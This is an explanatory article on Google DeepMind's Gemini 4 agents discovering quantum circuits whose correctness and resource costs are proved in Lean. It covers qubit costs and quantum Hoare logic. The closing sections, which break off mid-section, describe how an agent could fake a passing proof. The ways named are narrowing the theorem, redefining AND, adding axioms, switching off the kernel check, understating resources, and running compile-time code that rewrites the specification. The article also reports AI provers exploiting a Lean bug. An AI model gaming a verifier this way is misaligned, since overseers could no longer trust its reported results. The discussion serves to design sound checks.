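# Formal verification of the quantum circuits found by Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 agents

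## What Google announced in November 2026, and why the circuits could not simply be tested

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum-mechanical systems, and for some problems in physics and chemistry it should need far fewer steps than any ordinary computer. In November 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its quantum-computing group, Google Quantum AI, published a set of new programs for quantum computers. Teams of AI agents had designed the programs. The agents were language models from Google's Gemini 4 family that worked for long stretches with their own files and tools. Every program came with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification using a stated amount of computing resources, and software called Lean checked the proofs.

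*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the results. It is a preprint dated 9 November, and its third version followed on 17 November. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) presented the work to a wider public on DeepMind's website on 23 November. Anyone who installs Lean can recheck the proofs, which are in a public GitHub repository named "formal-quantum-computation", along with the Lean library they use and the problem specifications that the agents worked from.

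The agents worked on five problems:

| Problem | Where it matters | Logical qubits in the new circuit | Saving over the best earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing arcsin on 25-bit numbers | Loading numbers into quantum states | 100 | 290× |
| Parallel search of an unsorted list | General-purpose search | not part of the cost | up to 2.57× |
| Stopping power of hydrogen fuel | Laser-driven fusion | 4,338 | 11.8× |
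| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | Photochemistry | 6,033 | 8.22× |
| Energy levels of a cytochrome P450 enzyme | Drug metabolism | 333 | 2.49× |

Two other figures, 1.4× for search and 11× for fusion, are also in circulation. They come from an earlier abstract by Shirobokov and colleagues, and the values in the table replace them. For search, the saving is in the expected number of rounds of queries to the list. For the other four problems, it is in the number of logical qubits a circuit uses multiplied by the number of T gates it performs.

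Google published circuit designs and proofs about them, but nobody has run any of these circuits on a quantum computer. According to *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google stressed that the results show only a drop in the resources the algorithms require.

### Qubits, gates and the price of a circuit

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition and written as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The amplitudes a and b can be negative or complex, and their squared magnitudes give the probabilities of measuring 0 or 1. Engineers make qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light (Anthropic, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude*, 2026).

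A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits, and a circuit is a fixed sequence of gates. The NOT gate exchanges the amplitudes of 0 and 1. The controlled-NOT gate flips the second of two qubits wherever the first is 1. When branches of a superposition lead to the same state, amplitudes of opposite sign can cancel. Quantum algorithms get their advantage by arranging for the amplitudes of wrong answers to cancel.

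Every operation on a quantum computer except measurement and reset must be reversible, which complicates even simple arithmetic. For example, if the logical AND of two bits is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so the answer alone does not determine them. The Toffoli gate avoids this problem by keeping the inputs. It acts on three qubits and flips the third only when the first two are both 1. If the third qubit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND, and a second Toffoli gate undoes the first.

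A workspace qubit that starts at 0 like this is called an ancilla. It has to return to 0 before the computation ends. If it still holds the AND of two inputs, it carries information about them that prevents the branches of the superposition from cancelling as they should. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) also pointed out, in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, that a circuit working on a superposition cannot inspect an intermediate value and skip work that the value makes unnecessary. The circuit must therefore include the operations for every case, even those that matter for only a few inputs.

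Physical qubits are noisy, so error correction spreads the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many of them. Every qubit count in the table refers to logical qubits.

Error correction also changes which gates add the most overhead. The Clifford gates, which include NOT and controlled-NOT, add almost none. The control software can account for many of them by bookkeeping, or fold them into measurements. But Clifford gates alone are not enough for general quantum computing, and an ordinary computer can easily simulate a circuit that contains nothing else. The usual addition is the T gate, which leaves the amplitude of 0 unchanged and rotates the amplitude of 1 by 45 degrees in the complex plane. On the machines that Shirobokov and colleagues had in mind, each T gate uses up a specially prepared "magic state", and preparing these states accounts for most of the overhead.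 They counted a Toffoli gate as four T gates, which is the number needed to write an AND into a clean ancilla. Erasing the AND takes a measurement and a Clifford correction, so it uses no T gates.

They measure each circuit by its spacetime cost, Q·T, where Q is the largest number of logical qubits the circuit needs at any time, including ancillas, and T is its number of T gates. If the machine supplies magic states at a fixed rate, T determines the running time and Q determines the size of the machine, so the product reflects both.

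For example, a circuit that computes the AND of three bits needs three input qubits, one ancilla and one output qubit, for a total of five. One Toffoli gate writes the AND of the first two bits into the ancilla, and a second combines the ancilla with the third bit and writes the result into the output. At four T gates each, the two Toffoli gates use eight. Erasing the ancilla by measurement adds no T gates, so the spacetime cost is 5 × 8 = 40. A circuit that computes the same function but clears the ancilla with a third Toffoli gate uses twelve T gates and has a spacetime cost of 60.

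The real arcsin circuit has 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, for a product of 369,800. For the earlier design, Shirobokov and colleagues counted at least 245 qubits and 440,576 T gates, for a product of about 108 million. The ratio is about 292, which they reported as 290×. Nearly all of the saving comes from the T gates, whose number fell by a factor of 119, while the number of qubits fell by a factor of about two and a half.

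The score multiplies the number of qubits by the number of T gates because counting only one would encourage designs to overuse the other resource or repeat work. A design scored on T gates alone could use an unlimited number of extra qubits to avoid a few gates, and one scored on qubits alone could recompute values again and again to avoid storing them. The product discourages both, but it models one kind of machine. Hardware that prepares many magic states in parallel, or that needs fewer resources to store idle qubits than busy ones, would require a different weighting. This matters less for the three scientific simulations, because the new circuits use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than the designs they replace, so they score better under any weighting.

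### Why nobody could test them

People usually test a program by running it on some inputs and checking the answers. Without a quantum computer, testing a quantum circuit this way means simulating it on an ordinary computer. A straightforward simulation has to store every amplitude and update them all gate by gate, and the number of amplitudes doubles with each added qubit. One qubit has two amplitudes, for 0 and 1. Two qubits have four, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ.

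At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits fill about 17 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold. Fifty qubits fill about 18 petabytes. Every ten more qubits multiply the memory needed by roughly a thousand, so the 100 qubits of the arcsin circuit, the smallest in the table, would take about 10³⁰ amplitudes. The enzyme circuit, with 333 qubits, would take about 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For the 6,033 qubits of the light-sensitive molecule, the number of amplitudes has 1,817 digits.

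Clifford circuits are an exception to this rule, as are circuits that only move strings of 0s and 1s around in a disciplined way. The agents used this second exception during the first part of the arcsin work. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, until now anyone who wanted to check large numbers of AI-written quantum programs had to use only programs that ordinary computers could simulate, which limited the designs an AI could look for.

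The circuits could not be tested on existing quantum computers either. Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google’s 'Quantum Echoes' Marks First Verifiable Leap Beyond Supercomputers*, but the arcsin circuit needs 100 logical qubits, each of which takes many physical ones. Anthropic said the machines built so far have hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many of the algorithms that promise a practical advantage. Some of the circuits are also too long. The enzyme circuit has 1.3 billion T gates and the two largest simulations have about 100 billion each, while the first error-corrected machines are projected to run around a million operations.

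Testing the circuits would be difficult even on a large, reliable quantum computer. Each run ends in a measurement that returns one string of bits and destroys the superposition, so a tester can learn about the amplitudes only from statistics over many runs. A circuit can also pass every test on ordinary inputs and still be wrong. Suppose a circuit should leave a qubit unchanged but instead reverses the sign of the amplitude of 1. An input of 0 still gives 0, and an input of 1 still gives 1, because the sign does not affect the probabilities. But if the input is an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the circuit outputs the wrong state, which a later gate can turn into a definite 1 where the correct state would have given a definite 0.

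Testing a small version of a circuit, with a handful of electrons instead of 218, would catch many mistakes, but it would miss a register that is one bit too narrow for the large case, or an approximation whose errors add up only over hundreds of thousands of repetitions. Savings in this field often come from trimming the margins that prevent such errors.

Conventional software for optimising circuits usually avoids the problem by applying only rewriting rules already known to leave a circuit's function unchanged, as Gu and colleagues described. The result is correct by construction, but the software can produce only variations on the circuit it started from. Google's agents were meant to replace whole parts of an algorithm with new designs, so the correctness of each design had to be established another way.

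### What Lean does

Lean is a proof assistant. A person or an AI agent writes definitions, theorems and proofs in its formal language, which looks much like a programming language. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from a short list of logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they came up with it. This makes Lean suitable for work by AI agents, whose explanations can be fluent but wrong. Shirobokov and colleagues still needed a separate verifier to make sure that an agent had not quietly changed the theorem.

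A finite proof can cover more inputs than anyone could ever try by using symbols in place of particular values. Suppose two qubits have values a and b, and ⊕ means addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. In a circuit of three controlled-NOT gates, the first gate replaces the second value with a ⊕ b. The second gate, pointing the other way, replaces the first value with a ⊕ (a ⊕ b), which is b because a ⊕ a is always 0. The third, pointing the same way as the first, replaces the second value with b ⊕ (a ⊕ b), which is a, so the circuit swaps the two values whatever they are.

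The argument doesn't depend on the values of a and b, so it holds for all four combinations. It also holds if the circuit does the same to a thousand pairs of qubits, where a tester would have to check 2²⁰⁰⁰ different inputs. Superpositions need little extra argument because quantum gates are linear, so a gate acts on each term of a superposition separately and the results add up. A circuit that does the right thing to every string of 0s and 1s, including signs and phases, therefore does the right thing to every superposition of them.

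The same kind of reasoning works for long circuits. The fusion circuit repeats one block of gates about 747,000 times in an average run, and each block has roughly 141,500 T gates, which accounts for nearly all of the circuit's 106 billion. It is enough to prove once what a single block does and how large its error can be, and then to prove how the effects and errors add up over any number of repetitions. The T gates can be counted in a similar way, by multiplying the count for one block by the number of blocks. Google's library includes theorems about what a program does and theorems about the resources it uses. Proofs of the first kind use a quantum version of a logic that computer scientists have long used for ordinary programs.

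These theorems give the number of T gates in a circuit and a limit on the error in its result if every gate works perfectly. They do not account for noise in a physical machine. They also depend on a specification that people wrote by hand, which defines what the program has to do and how to count its T gates. Lean cannot check whether that specification describes the problem the researchers had in mind.

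## How a quantum program is proved correct in Lean

Lean has no built-in notion of a quantum program, so before anyone can prove a circuit correct, someone has to define what a program is, what it does to the qubits, when it is correct and how to count its gates. Shirobokov and colleagues wrote a library of these definitions and general theorems about them that the agents could use in their proofs. The library follows a logic that Feng and Ying set out in *Quantum Hoare logic with classical variables* (2020).

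In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare published the original Hoare logic, a method for proving ordinary programs correct. Its basic statement, a Hoare triple, consists of a precondition on the state before the program runs, the program, and a postcondition on the state afterwards. An example is {x > 0} x := x + 1 {x > 1}.

The easiest way to prove this triple is to work backwards. The program replaces x by x + 1, so x > 1 holds afterwards exactly when x + 1 > 1 holds beforehand, that is, when x > 0. This is the weakest precondition, the least demanding one that guarantees the result. A stricter precondition, such as x > 5, also guarantees it. For a longer program, one finds the weakest precondition of the last command, uses it as the postcondition of the command before, and continues to the beginning. The quantum version works the same way, but its conditions are matrices.

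### The programming language

A program in Google's library works on ordinary integer variables and one register of qubits. It can assign a value to a variable, reset the register to all zeros, apply a unitary operation to it, or measure qubits and store the outcome in a variable. A unitary operation is any reversible transformation that quantum mechanics allows, including single gates and whole circuits without measurements. Commands can run in sequence. An "if" command chooses between two programs, and a "while" command repeats a program as long as a condition holds. The language also has "skip", which does nothing, and "abort", which halts without a result.

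The conditions in "if" and "while" can refer only to ordinary variables, so a program must measure a qubit before reacting to it, and measuring changes the qubit. Realistic quantum algorithms measure qubits frequently, and between measurements they do ordinary arithmetic and count loops. A language without ordinary variables would have to store every loop counter in qubits, and each added qubit doubles the size of the matrices in the proof.

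### States

The state of the qubits after a measurement depends on chance, and physicists describe such a state by a density matrix. For a qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, this is a two-by-two matrix with |a|² and |b|² on the diagonal and ab* and a*b in the other two places, where the star stands for complex conjugation. Physicists write this matrix as |ψ⟩⟨ψ|, where ψ stands for the state. The diagonal holds the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1, and the other entries hold information about signs and phases. If the qubit could be in any of several states, its density matrix is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities.

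Two qubits can have different lists of possible states and probabilities even though no measurement can tell the qubits apart. D'Hondt and Panangaden gave an example in *Quantum Weakest Preconditions*. One person tosses a coin and prepares a qubit in |0⟩ or |1⟩. Another tosses a coin and prepares a qubit in |+⟩, which is (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, or |−⟩, which is (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The two lists share no states, but the qubits have the same density matrix, with ½ twice on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A logic based on lists could contain a condition that held for the first qubit and failed for the second, and no experiment could check it.

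The library represents the integer variables and the quantum register together as a classical-quantum state, Δ. For each setting σ of the integer variables, Δ(σ) is the register's density matrix in that case, multiplied by the probability of the case. For example, measuring a qubit in |+⟩ and storing the outcome in x gives ½|0⟩⟨0| for x = 0 and ½|1⟩⟨1| for x = 1. The trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the probability of that setting. These probabilities add up to at most 1, and any shortfall is the probability that the program never finishes.

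### Conditions with values between 0 and 1

In ordinary Hoare logic, a state either meets a condition or does not. A qubit in |+⟩ only partly meets the condition "the qubit is in |0⟩", because measuring it gives 0 half the time. Quantum Hoare logic therefore gives each condition a value between 0 and 1, the probability that the state passes a test for that condition.

The test is also a matrix, M, and its value for a register with density matrix ρ is tr(Mρ), the trace of their product. The matrix |0⟩⟨0| tests for |0⟩, so its value is 1 for |0⟩, ½ for |+⟩ and 0 for |1⟩. Every state passes the identity matrix I with probability 1, ½I with probability ½ and the zero matrix with probability 0. A matrix qualifies as a condition if it is Hermitian, meaning that it equals its conjugate transpose, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. D'Hondt and Panangaden proved that these are exactly the Hermitian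 matrices whose value lies between 0 and 1 for every state. A condition M is below a condition N, written M ≤ N, if the value of M is no higher than the value of N for every state.

Some quantum logics use conditions that are either true or false, depending on whether the state lies entirely within a given set of allowed states. This makes proofs simpler, but as Feng and Ying pointed out, such logics can't verify an algorithm that succeeds only with some probability, such as Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum method for searching a list. In Feng and Ying's logic, the precondition for Grover's algorithm is a number, its probability of success, and the postcondition is that the output is one of the items sought.

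A condition can also depend on the integer variables. It then assigns a matrix Θ(σ) to every setting σ, and its value for the state Δ is the expectation

E[Δ ⊨ Θ] = Σ tr(Θ(σ)Δ(σ)),

where the sum runs over all settings. Take the state after the measurement of |+⟩ above. The condition |0⟩⟨0|, whatever x is, has the value ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. Another possible condition is that the qubit agrees with x, which means |0⟩⟨0| if x = 0 and |1⟩⟨1| if x = 1. Its value is ½ + ½ = 1.

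### The quantum Hoare triple

Write P(Δ) for the state that program P produces from Δ. The triple {Θ} P {Ψ} is true if

E[Δ ⊨ Θ] ≤ E[P(Δ) ⊨ Ψ]

for every starting state Δ. The value of the precondition is thus a guaranteed minimum for the value of the postcondition. With the precondition I, the program has to reach the postcondition with certainty from every start. With ½I, it has to do so at least half the time.

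This is a total triple, so a run that never finishes counts as a failure. Feng and Ying also defined a partial version, in which unfinished runs count as successes, so an endless loop satisfies every partial triple. Shirobokov and colleagues left that version out.

A total triple is also empty if its precondition is the zero matrix, because the left side of the inequality is then always 0 and the triple is true of any program. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *QEDIA* describes a separate Lean library for quantum programs, guarded against this by having Lean check that each precondition has a positive value for at least one input.

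### Working backwards

The inequality covers infinitely many starting states, so nobody can check it state by state. Weakest preconditions reduce it to a comparison of matrices. Each command has a rule that turns the postcondition Ψ into the weakest precondition, written wp(P, Ψ):

| Command | Weakest precondition |
|---|---|
| skip | Ψ |
| abort | 0 |
| x := e | Ψ with e in place of x |
| reset | k·I, where k is the value of Ψ when all qubits are 0 |
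| apply U | U†ΨU |
| x := measure | the sum of Mₒ†Ψ(x = o)Mₒ over all outcomes o |
| P₁, then P₂ | wp(P₁, wp(P₂, Ψ)) |
| if b then P₁ else P₂ | wp(P₁, Ψ) where b is true, wp(P₂, Ψ) where it is false |
| while b do P | the limit of the preconditions for at most 0, 1, 2, … rounds |

U† undoes U. Each matrix Mₒ describes what the measurement outcome o does to the state. For an ordinary measurement of one qubit, the matrices are M₀ = |0⟩⟨0| and M₁ = |1⟩⟨1|.

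The rules are useful because of an exact equation:

E[Δ ⊨ wp(P, Ψ)] = E[P(Δ) ⊨ Ψ].

Testing the weakest precondition before the program gives the same probability as testing the postcondition after it. The triple {Θ} P {Ψ} is therefore true exactly when Θ ≤ wp(P, Ψ). Feng and Ying proved on paper that the two probabilities are equal, one command at a time, and Google's library contains a Lean proof for every program in the language.

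### An example by hand

The Hadamard gate, H, turns |0⟩ into |+⟩ and |1⟩ into |−⟩, and a second H undoes the first. The NOT gate has the symbol X. Consider this program for one qubit:

1. Apply H.
2. Measure the qubit and store the outcome in x.
3. If x = 1, apply X.

The program should leave the qubit in |0⟩ whatever state it starts in, so the triple to prove has precondition I and postcondition |0⟩⟨0|.

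The proof starts from step 3. If x = 1, the program applies X, and the rule for unitary operations gives X|0⟩⟨0|X = |1⟩⟨1|. If x = 0, the program does nothing, and the condition stays |0⟩⟨0|. So the condition before step 3 is that the qubit is in state |x⟩.

The rule for measurement turns this into a sum of two terms. Outcome 0 contributes M₀|0⟩⟨0|M₀ = |0⟩⟨0|, and outcome 1 contributes M₁|1⟩⟨1|M₁ = |1⟩⟨1|. They add up to I. Step 1 then gives HIH = I. The weakest precondition is the identity, so the program succeeds with certainty from every starting state, including superpositions.

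Suppose an agent deletes step 3 to save a gate. The measurement rule then uses the postcondition |0⟩⟨0| for both values of x. Outcome 0 contributes |0⟩⟨0| as before, but outcome 1 contributes M₁|0⟩⟨0|M₁ = 0. Going back through H gives H|0⟩⟨0|H = |+⟩⟨+|. A qubit that starts in |+⟩ still always ends in |0⟩, so testing only that input would not reveal the error. The shorter program succeeds half the time from |0⟩ and never from |−⟩. The claimed triple would need I ≤ |+⟩⟨+|, which is false, so it cannot be proved in Lean.

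The agent could still prove a weaker statement about the shorter program. If a reset comes first, applying the reset rule to |+⟩⟨+|, whose expectation value in |0⟩ is ½, gives the weakest precondition ½I. The reset followed by H and a measurement therefore leaves the qubit in |0⟩ with probability ½, whatever its initial state.

### Loops

Suppose the program repeats until the measurement gives 0. It sets x to 1 and then, while x = 1, resets the qubit, applies H and measures the qubit into x. The postcondition is again |0⟩⟨0|.

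The rule for loops takes the limit of the preconditions for at most 0, 1, 2, … rounds. With no rounds allowed, the program cannot finish when x = 1, so the precondition is 0. With at most one round, the precondition is ½I, as calculated above. A second round gives the program another chance in the half of cases where the first fails, which raises the precondition to ¾I. A third raises it to ⅞I, and so on. The limit is I, so the loop finishes with the qubit in |0⟩ with probability 1, even though no fixed number of rounds is always enough. The rule depends on a result that D'Hondt and Panangaden proved for matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, that a rising sequence of conditions has a limit that is itself a condition.

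For most loops it is easier to guess a formula that holds after every round, called a loop invariant, and then check a single round. Ren and colleagues gave the example of a program for applying a one-qubit gate that is hard to build directly. To save T gates, the program runs a circuit on the data qubit and an ancilla and then measures the ancilla. Each attempt succeeds with probability ¾. If it fails, the data qubit is unchanged and the program can try again, up to N times.

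After k failures, the chance that one of the remaining N − k attempts will succeed should be 1 − (¼)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Checking one round is enough to verify this. The next attempt succeeds with probability ¾ and fails with probability ¼. If it fails, the formula for k + 1 failures gives the chance of a later success. The total is ¾ + ¼(1 − (¼)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻¹), which equals 1 − (¼)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. At the start k is 0, so this one proof shows that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − (¼)ᴺ for every N.

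### Subroutines and clean ancillas

In the examples so far, one postcondition was enough. An adder or other subroutine inside a large circuit has to meet a stronger requirement. It must apply a particular unitary operation U to its target qubits, whatever state they are in, and return its ancillas to 0.

The library's definition of such a subroutine uses a whole family of triples. A program P realizes U cleanly if the following is true for every condition M on the register:

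{the ancillas are 0, and M would hold after U} P {the ancillas are 0, and M holds}.

The rule for unitary operations expresses "M would hold after U" as the matrix U†MU. The definition therefore requires that, from any input with clean ancillas, P end with clean ancillas and satisfy M at least as often as U would.

If M covers only a few conditions, the triple can be true for all of them even though P is wrong. In the sign error that ordinary tests miss, U should leave a qubit unchanged, but P reverses the sign of the amplitude of |1⟩. The triple is still true for M = |0⟩⟨0| and M = |1⟩⟨1|. It is false for M = |+⟩⟨+| because the precondition has the value 1 on the input |+⟩, but P turns |+⟩ into |−⟩, for which the postcondition has the value 0.

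A suitable choice of M exposes any other error in the same way. Suppose U would turn an input state with clean ancillas into |φ⟩, and let M = |φ⟩⟨φ|. The precondition then has the value 1, so the postcondition must too. Only |φ⟩ gives this postcondition the value 1, so P must produce |φ⟩. Because M can be any condition, this argument works for every such input, and P must act exactly as U does.

Although the definition uses the words "at least as often", P cannot meet a condition M more often than U would, because the opposite of M, which is I − M, is also a condition. If P met M more often, it would meet I − M less often, and the triple for I − M would be false. Feng and Ying proved more generally that if one state scores at least as high as another on every condition, the difference between their matrices has no negative eigenvalues. When both matrices have trace 1, the two states are equal.

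The definition also rules out programs that leave ancillas dirty. Suppose a program computes the AND of two qubits in an ancilla and leaves it there. For the input 11, the ancilla ends as 1, so the postcondition has the value 0 even if M is the identity. The definition also covers qubits that are neither targets nor ancillas, because M can refer to the whole register and U does not act on those qubits.

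P may still multiply the entire state by a common phase, which no measurement can detect. A specification that covers only strings of 0s and 1s would allow much more, because P could then give each string a different phase. Ren and colleagues ran into this problem with the quantum Fourier transform, a standard building block that converts numbers into patterns of phases. Their first triple covered every string of 0s and 1s as input, but they had to add a second, for an equal superposition of all strings, to fix the relative phases.

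### Proving what a program costs

The library has two ways to count resources. The simpler one is for circuits, which the library builds from nine kinds of elementary gate: Clifford gates, the T gate, the swap of two qubits and the Toffoli gate. Lean goes through the list of gates and counts each kind separately, and the specification sets the weight of each kind, such as four T gates for a Toffoli gate. The number of qubits is part of the circuit's type in Lean, which determines how other definitions can use the circuit. An agent therefore cannot add an ancilla without changing the type and the qubit count.

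Circuits of this kind can also contain measurements and branches. A measurement adds nothing to the gate count, and a branch adds the count of whichever side has more gates, so the total is an upper bound for any run. If a circuit applies twelve T gates when a measurement gives 1 and none when it gives 0, the count is twelve, even if 1 is a rare outcome.

This method fails for a loop with no limit on its number of rounds, because such a loop has no worst case, so the library computes an expected cost instead. The specification assigns a number to each assignment, reset, measurement and unitary operation. Each number is weighted by the probability of reaching that command, which is the total trace of the state at that point. The expected cost of an "if" command is the sum of the expected costs of its two branches, each weighted by its probability. If the outcome 1 in the example has probability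 ¼, the expected number of T gates is three.

Suppose H has cost 1 and every other operation has cost 0 in the loop that resets a qubit, applies H and measures, repeating until the result is 0. The first round always runs, so it adds 1 to the expected cost. The second runs with probability ½ and adds ½, the third runs with probability ¼ and adds ¼, and so on, for a total of 2. The library also has a theorem that avoids this infinite sum by bounding a loop's expected cost by the cost of one round times the expected number of rounds. The weakest-precondition rules can provide a bound on that number.

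The same calculation shows the benefit of the repeat-until-success circuit in Ren and colleagues' example. Each attempt uses two T gates and succeeds with probability ¾. Without a limit on the number of attempts, the program makes 4/3 attempts on average and uses about 2.7 T gates. A fixed limit can only lower this average.

A specification can require either a number at one fixed problem size, as for arcsin, or a bound that holds as the size N grows. This bound often has the form c·Nᵃ. The specification then ranks designs by the exponent a and uses the factor c to break ties, because a smaller exponent always gives a smaller bound once N is large enough.

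People write the specification and freeze it before the agents start. The agents then supply the circuit, its claimed cost and the proofs.

### Earlier logics and proof tools

Most of this logic is older than Google's project. In 2006 D'Hondt and Panangaden introduced matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 as conditions and defined quantum weakest preconditions. In *Hoare Logic for Quantum Programs* (2009), Ying developed their idea into a set of proof rules that he described as the first complete Hoare logic for quantum programs. Complete means that the rules can prove every true triple, provided that one can settle the comparisons between matrices. Ying's programs had only quantum variables, so an integer had to be represented by a quantum system with infinitely many basis states.

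Feng and Ying replaced these with ordinary integers and kept every quantum variable finite. To show that the logic could handle real algorithms, they proved on paper that the whole of Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers is correct, including the ordinary arithmetic around its quantum part. Ying later developed another version in *A Practical Quantum Hoare Logic with Classical Variables, I* (2024), which Google's library also draws on. This version adds features that programmers expect, such as arrays of qubits and gates whose settings depend on a variable.

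Paper proofs of this kind are long and easy to get wrong, so researchers began moving them into proof assistants. Liu and colleagues put Ying's logic into the proof assistant Isabelle and used it to verify Grover's algorithm (*Formal Verification of Quantum Algorithms Using Quantum Hoare Logic*, 2019). As far as they knew, nobody had done this for a quantum Hoare logic before. Their tool, QHLProver, covers partial correctness only.

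Much of the other work used Rocq, a proof assistant known as Coq until recently. SQIR, from 2021, is a Rocq library for circuits. Its developers used it to build a circuit optimiser proved never to change what a circuit does, and a verified implementation of Shor's algorithm from 2023 also builds on it. CoqQ, from 2023, covers programs with loops and both partial and total correctness, but like QHLProver it lacks ordinary variables, which CoqQLR has. *Local Reasoning about Probabilistic Behaviour for Classical–Quantum Programs* (2023) describes CoqQLR's logic, which is designed for statements about probabilities that involve only part of a program's state.

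Lean came later to quantum programs, but it already had much of the mathematics. Its main mathematical library, Mathlib, contains the linear algebra, and Lean-QuantumInfo adds density matrices and other basic objects of quantum information. Google's library provides a programming language and a program logic, which neither of them has. Two other groups released Lean frameworks for quantum programs in October 2026, a month before Google's paper. One is QEDIA, and *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing et al., 2026) describes the other. Unlike the earlier Hoare-logic tools, Google's library supports proofs about worst-case and expected resource use, which an agent needs to show that a new circuit is an improvement as well as correct.

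### What Google changed

Shirobokov and colleagues simplified Feng and Ying's language by making all ordinary variables integers, removing the command for choosing a random number, and replacing the separate quantum variables with a single register. This register can hold anything that a finite number of smaller ones could, but a proof about a two-qubit gate has to include an explicit description of how the gate acts on the whole register.

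Shirobokov and colleagues also had to repair a definition. Feng and Ying allowed a condition to vary with the integer variables only in ways that a logical formula can describe. While putting this definition into Lean, Shirobokov and colleagues found that a rising sequence of such conditions does not always have a limit of the same kind, although Feng and Ying had considered it easy to see that it does. For example, let S be a set of integers, and let the nth condition be I if x is one of the first n members of S and 0 otherwise. Each condition is allowed because a formula can list n integers. Their limit is I exactly when x is in S, but there are more sets of integers than formulas, so for most sets no formula describes the limit. The rule for loops needs that limit, so Google's version accepts any true-or-false function of the variables, with or without a formula, and allows only finitely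 many variables.

Lean already had tools that could have saved some of this work. Its vcgen tactic automatically works out what remains to be proved about a program, and the Loom framework helps people build verifiers for new programming languages. Both require the conditions to form a complete lattice, meaning that every collection of conditions has a least upper bound, the strongest condition that follows from each of them. True-or-false conditions meet this requirement. For example, the least upper bound of "x is positive" and "x is even" is "x is positive or even".

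Two quantum conditions may have no least upper bound, even for one qubit. Take A = ½|0⟩⟨0| and B = ½|1⟩⟨1|. The condition ½I is above both, and no smaller condition is, so a least upper bound would have to be ½I. Every other condition above A and B would then also be above ½I. But 0.8|+⟩⟨+| + 0.4|−⟩⟨−| is above A and B and not above ½I, because its value for the state |−⟩ is 0.4 and the value of ½I is 0.5. Rising sequences of conditions still have limits. The rule for loops requires only that, but vcgen and Loom require more, so Shirobokov and colleagues had to write the logic and its weakest-precondition rules from scratch.

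## How the agents' proofs were checked, and what the check leaves to people

For each of the five problems, people first wrote a Lean file by hand. Shirobokov and colleagues call this file the problem specification. It defines the task and states the theorems that a solution has to prove. It leaves gaps for the solution, each marked with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing definition or proof.

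The circuit for the AND of three bits, with its cost of 40 or 60, can serve as a small example. A specification for it would have five gaps:

1. the number of ancillas
2. the circuit
3. its claimed cost
4. a proof that the circuit writes the AND of the three inputs into the output qubit and returns its ancillas to 0
5. a proof that the number of qubits times the number of T gates equals the claimed cost

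The specification for the fusion problem has the same five gaps. Agents may not change anything outside them, such as the definition of AND, the meaning of a clean ancilla or the weight given to a Toffoli gate. The researchers tie the file to one version of the code repository, so later edits to the library cannot change the file's meaning.

Each researcher then ran a separate team of agents and chose its setup, which could be a single agent improving one design or a hierarchy with specialists for subroutines, error analysis and Lean proofs. The large runs used a model called Gemini 4 Carbon. The researchers prompted the agents to reduce the resources a circuit needed but didn't suggest how, since they had put their knowledge of the subject into the specification. Agents could look for designs with any method, including derivations in plain English, simulations and numerical optimisation,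 but none of this counted as evidence. A design counted only when an agent had filled every gap and the result had passed an external check.

Suppose three agents work on the AND example. The first two submit the circuits that cost 60 and 40. Both agents can fill every gap, and the circuit that costs 40 becomes the record. The third agent submits a circuit with a single Toffoli gate, which writes the AND of the first two bits into the output and ignores the third bit. This circuit uses four qubits and four T gates, for a cost of 16. But it outputs 1 for the input 110, where the right answer is 0, so no valid proof can fill the fourth gap.

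### Why a proof that compiles is not enough

Lean runs inside the agents' workspace, where its error messages help them repair their proofs. But agents can also edit the files there, so the third agent could get Lean to accept its faulty circuit. It could restrict the theorem to inputs whose third bit is 1, for which the circuit works, or keep the theorem's wording and change the definition of AND. It could also add the missing fact as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or switch off the kernel's check with a debugging option. An agent with a correct circuit could still understate the resources the circuit needs. Shirobokov and colleagues designed their check with these tricks in mind.

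An agent can produce a false proof without trying to cheat. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20 that could make the "apply?" command report success even though the kernel had never checked a complete proof. At least three proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. They expect AI provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such flaw, because the training rewards whatever the checker accepts.

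*Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The check marks in Lean's editor catch unfinished proofs and unintentional bugs, but only in the theorem on the screen. A command that lists axioms also finds unfinished proofs and added axioms in everything the theorem depends on. The lean4checker tool runs the stored proofs through Lean's kernel again, which exposes theorems that bypassed it the first time. None of these checks protects against a file that changes how Lean reads the theorem or one that attacks the computer.

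Such files are possible because Lean is also a general programming language, so a proof file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. Such a program could redefine a symbol so that the theorem looks the same but means something else, or overwrite the specification on disk. Any later check on the same computer would then be unreliable.

### The external check

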